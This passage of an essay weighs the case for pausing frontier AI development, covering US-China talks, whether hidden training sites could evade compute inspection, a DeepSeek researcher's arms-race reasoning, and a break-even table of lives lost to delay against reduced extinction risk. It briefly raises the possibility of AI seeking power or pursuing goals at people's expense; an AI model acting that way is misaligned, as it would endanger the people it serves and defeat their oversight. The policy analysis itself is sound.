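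Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it AI throughout.

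Neither government promised to limit anything, so the talks are weak evidence that China would accept a pause. They do count against the claim that the two countries cannot discuss the subject.

### Could anyone check compliance?

If one side could secretly break a pause, the side that complied would be at a disadvantage. Training a frontier model used to require so many chips in one place that inspectors could look for the building and its power supply. Better training methods make this kind of inspection harder. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations per second, would need more than three years to perform 10^26 calculations. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, then after two years the same site could train an equally capable model in about 130 days.

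Yudkowsky and Soares set their limit at a handful of chips because they expect methods to keep improving, and they would also ban the research that improves them. Such a treaty would be easier to break secretly than a limit on giant data centres, but cheats would have less to build on. Inspectors could track new chips from the few factories that make the best ones, but they would also have to find the millions already sold.

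"AI 2040", a plan that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with co-authors and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, proposes openness instead. The United States and China would delay superintelligence by making their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that each could see that the other was not racing. But this transparency would also share research methods, making a secret project easier for anyone who leaves the agreement.

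Even perfect inspection would not help if China saw no reason to sign a treaty. alesziegler, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Chinese leaders might accept an equal limit on both countries but would not agree to stay behind. They have seen China catch up in many technologies since 1990 and expect it to do so again. If this is right, American politicians who want a treaty would have to choose between a verified pause and a permanent lead.

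Individual developers face a similar problem. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his specialised programming skills within a year, but reasons that if he held back, other companies would build the same models anyway. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share powerful AI widely. A pause that bound everyone would remove his concern that others will build the models if he stops, but one that American companies designed to protect their lead would give him more reason to distrust them and keep working.

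### A break-even calculation

The benefits and dangers can be put on the same scale, if only roughly. The following calculation is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. Let B be the number of lives that a one-year delay would cost, N the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and F the value of the future generations it would prevent, counted in present lives. The delay repays its cost if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than

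Δp = B / (N + F)

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose mature AI would prevent half of those deaths, and a pause would delay it by one year. Then B is 30 million. For human extinction, N is about 8 billion.

| Catastrophe | Value given to future generations | Necessary reduction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | 0.375 percentage points, or 1 in 270 |
| Extinction | The same as everyone now alive | 0.19 points, or 1 in 530 |
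| Extinction | 100 times everyone now alive | 0.004 points, or 1 in 27,000 |
| One billion deaths | None | 3 points |
| Ten million deaths | None | Impossible, since the delay costs more lives |

If the risk of extinction is 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a one-year pause would have to lower it to about 4.6% to justify the delay without counting future generations. That 7.5% relative reduction does not seem an unreasonable hope for a year of concentrated safety research. If the risk is only 0.1%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay unless future generations counted for nearly three times as much as everyone alive.

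How much future generations should count is a philosophical question. Thorstad mentions philosophers who hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. On that view, F is zero. Others think that losing all future generations would be by far the worst part of extinction. If F is large enough, almost any reduction in the risk would justify a year's delay. That should worry anyone who distrusts arguments that multiply very small probabilities by very large numbers.

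The last row shows that if AI would save 30 million lives a year, even preventing a catastrophe that killed ten million people would not justify a year's delay. The case for a pause therefore rests mostly on the risk of extinction or something close to it. But 30 million is a generous assumption. If AI would save only one million lives a year, reducing the risk of that smaller catastrophe by ten percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. For extinction, not counting future generations, the required reduction would fall to 0.0125 percentage points.

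The reduction also has to be net of any risk the pause adds elsewhere. If a pause lowered the risk from American models by one point but raised the risk from a careless rival by 0.8 points, the net reduction would be only 0.2 points, which is too little in the first row and barely enough in the second. If researchers learned nothing during the year, the pause would only postpone the danger, and just as many lives would be lost to the delay.

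### Where the sides really part

The case for or against a pause depends mainly on three estimates, although much of the public argument concerns motives and labels. One is the size of the risk. Thorstad has seen no good argument that AI will seek power to a catastrophic degree, while Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Better tests could narrow this disagreement somewhat, for example by showing whether larger models are more or less likely to pursue a goal at people's expense, but they cannot settle it because it is partly about models that do not exist.

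People who agree about the risk may disagree about what extra time would achieve. Amodei expects a year or two of work on current models to help greatly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to help little, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society would learn more by using AI than by waiting. This question is easier to investigate than the others. Developers could publish a list of the safety problems they expect to solve in a year, and outsiders could check whether they had. A legislator who hears a request for more time can reasonably ask for such a list.

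Supporters and opponents of a treaty also disagree about whether rivals would comply. Supporters think China would stop if the United States did, because continuing would endanger both. Opponents think China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. American politicians have little direct evidence either way, because their government has never offered China a limit that would bind both countries equally. It has restricted China's access to chips and, since September, agreed to talk.
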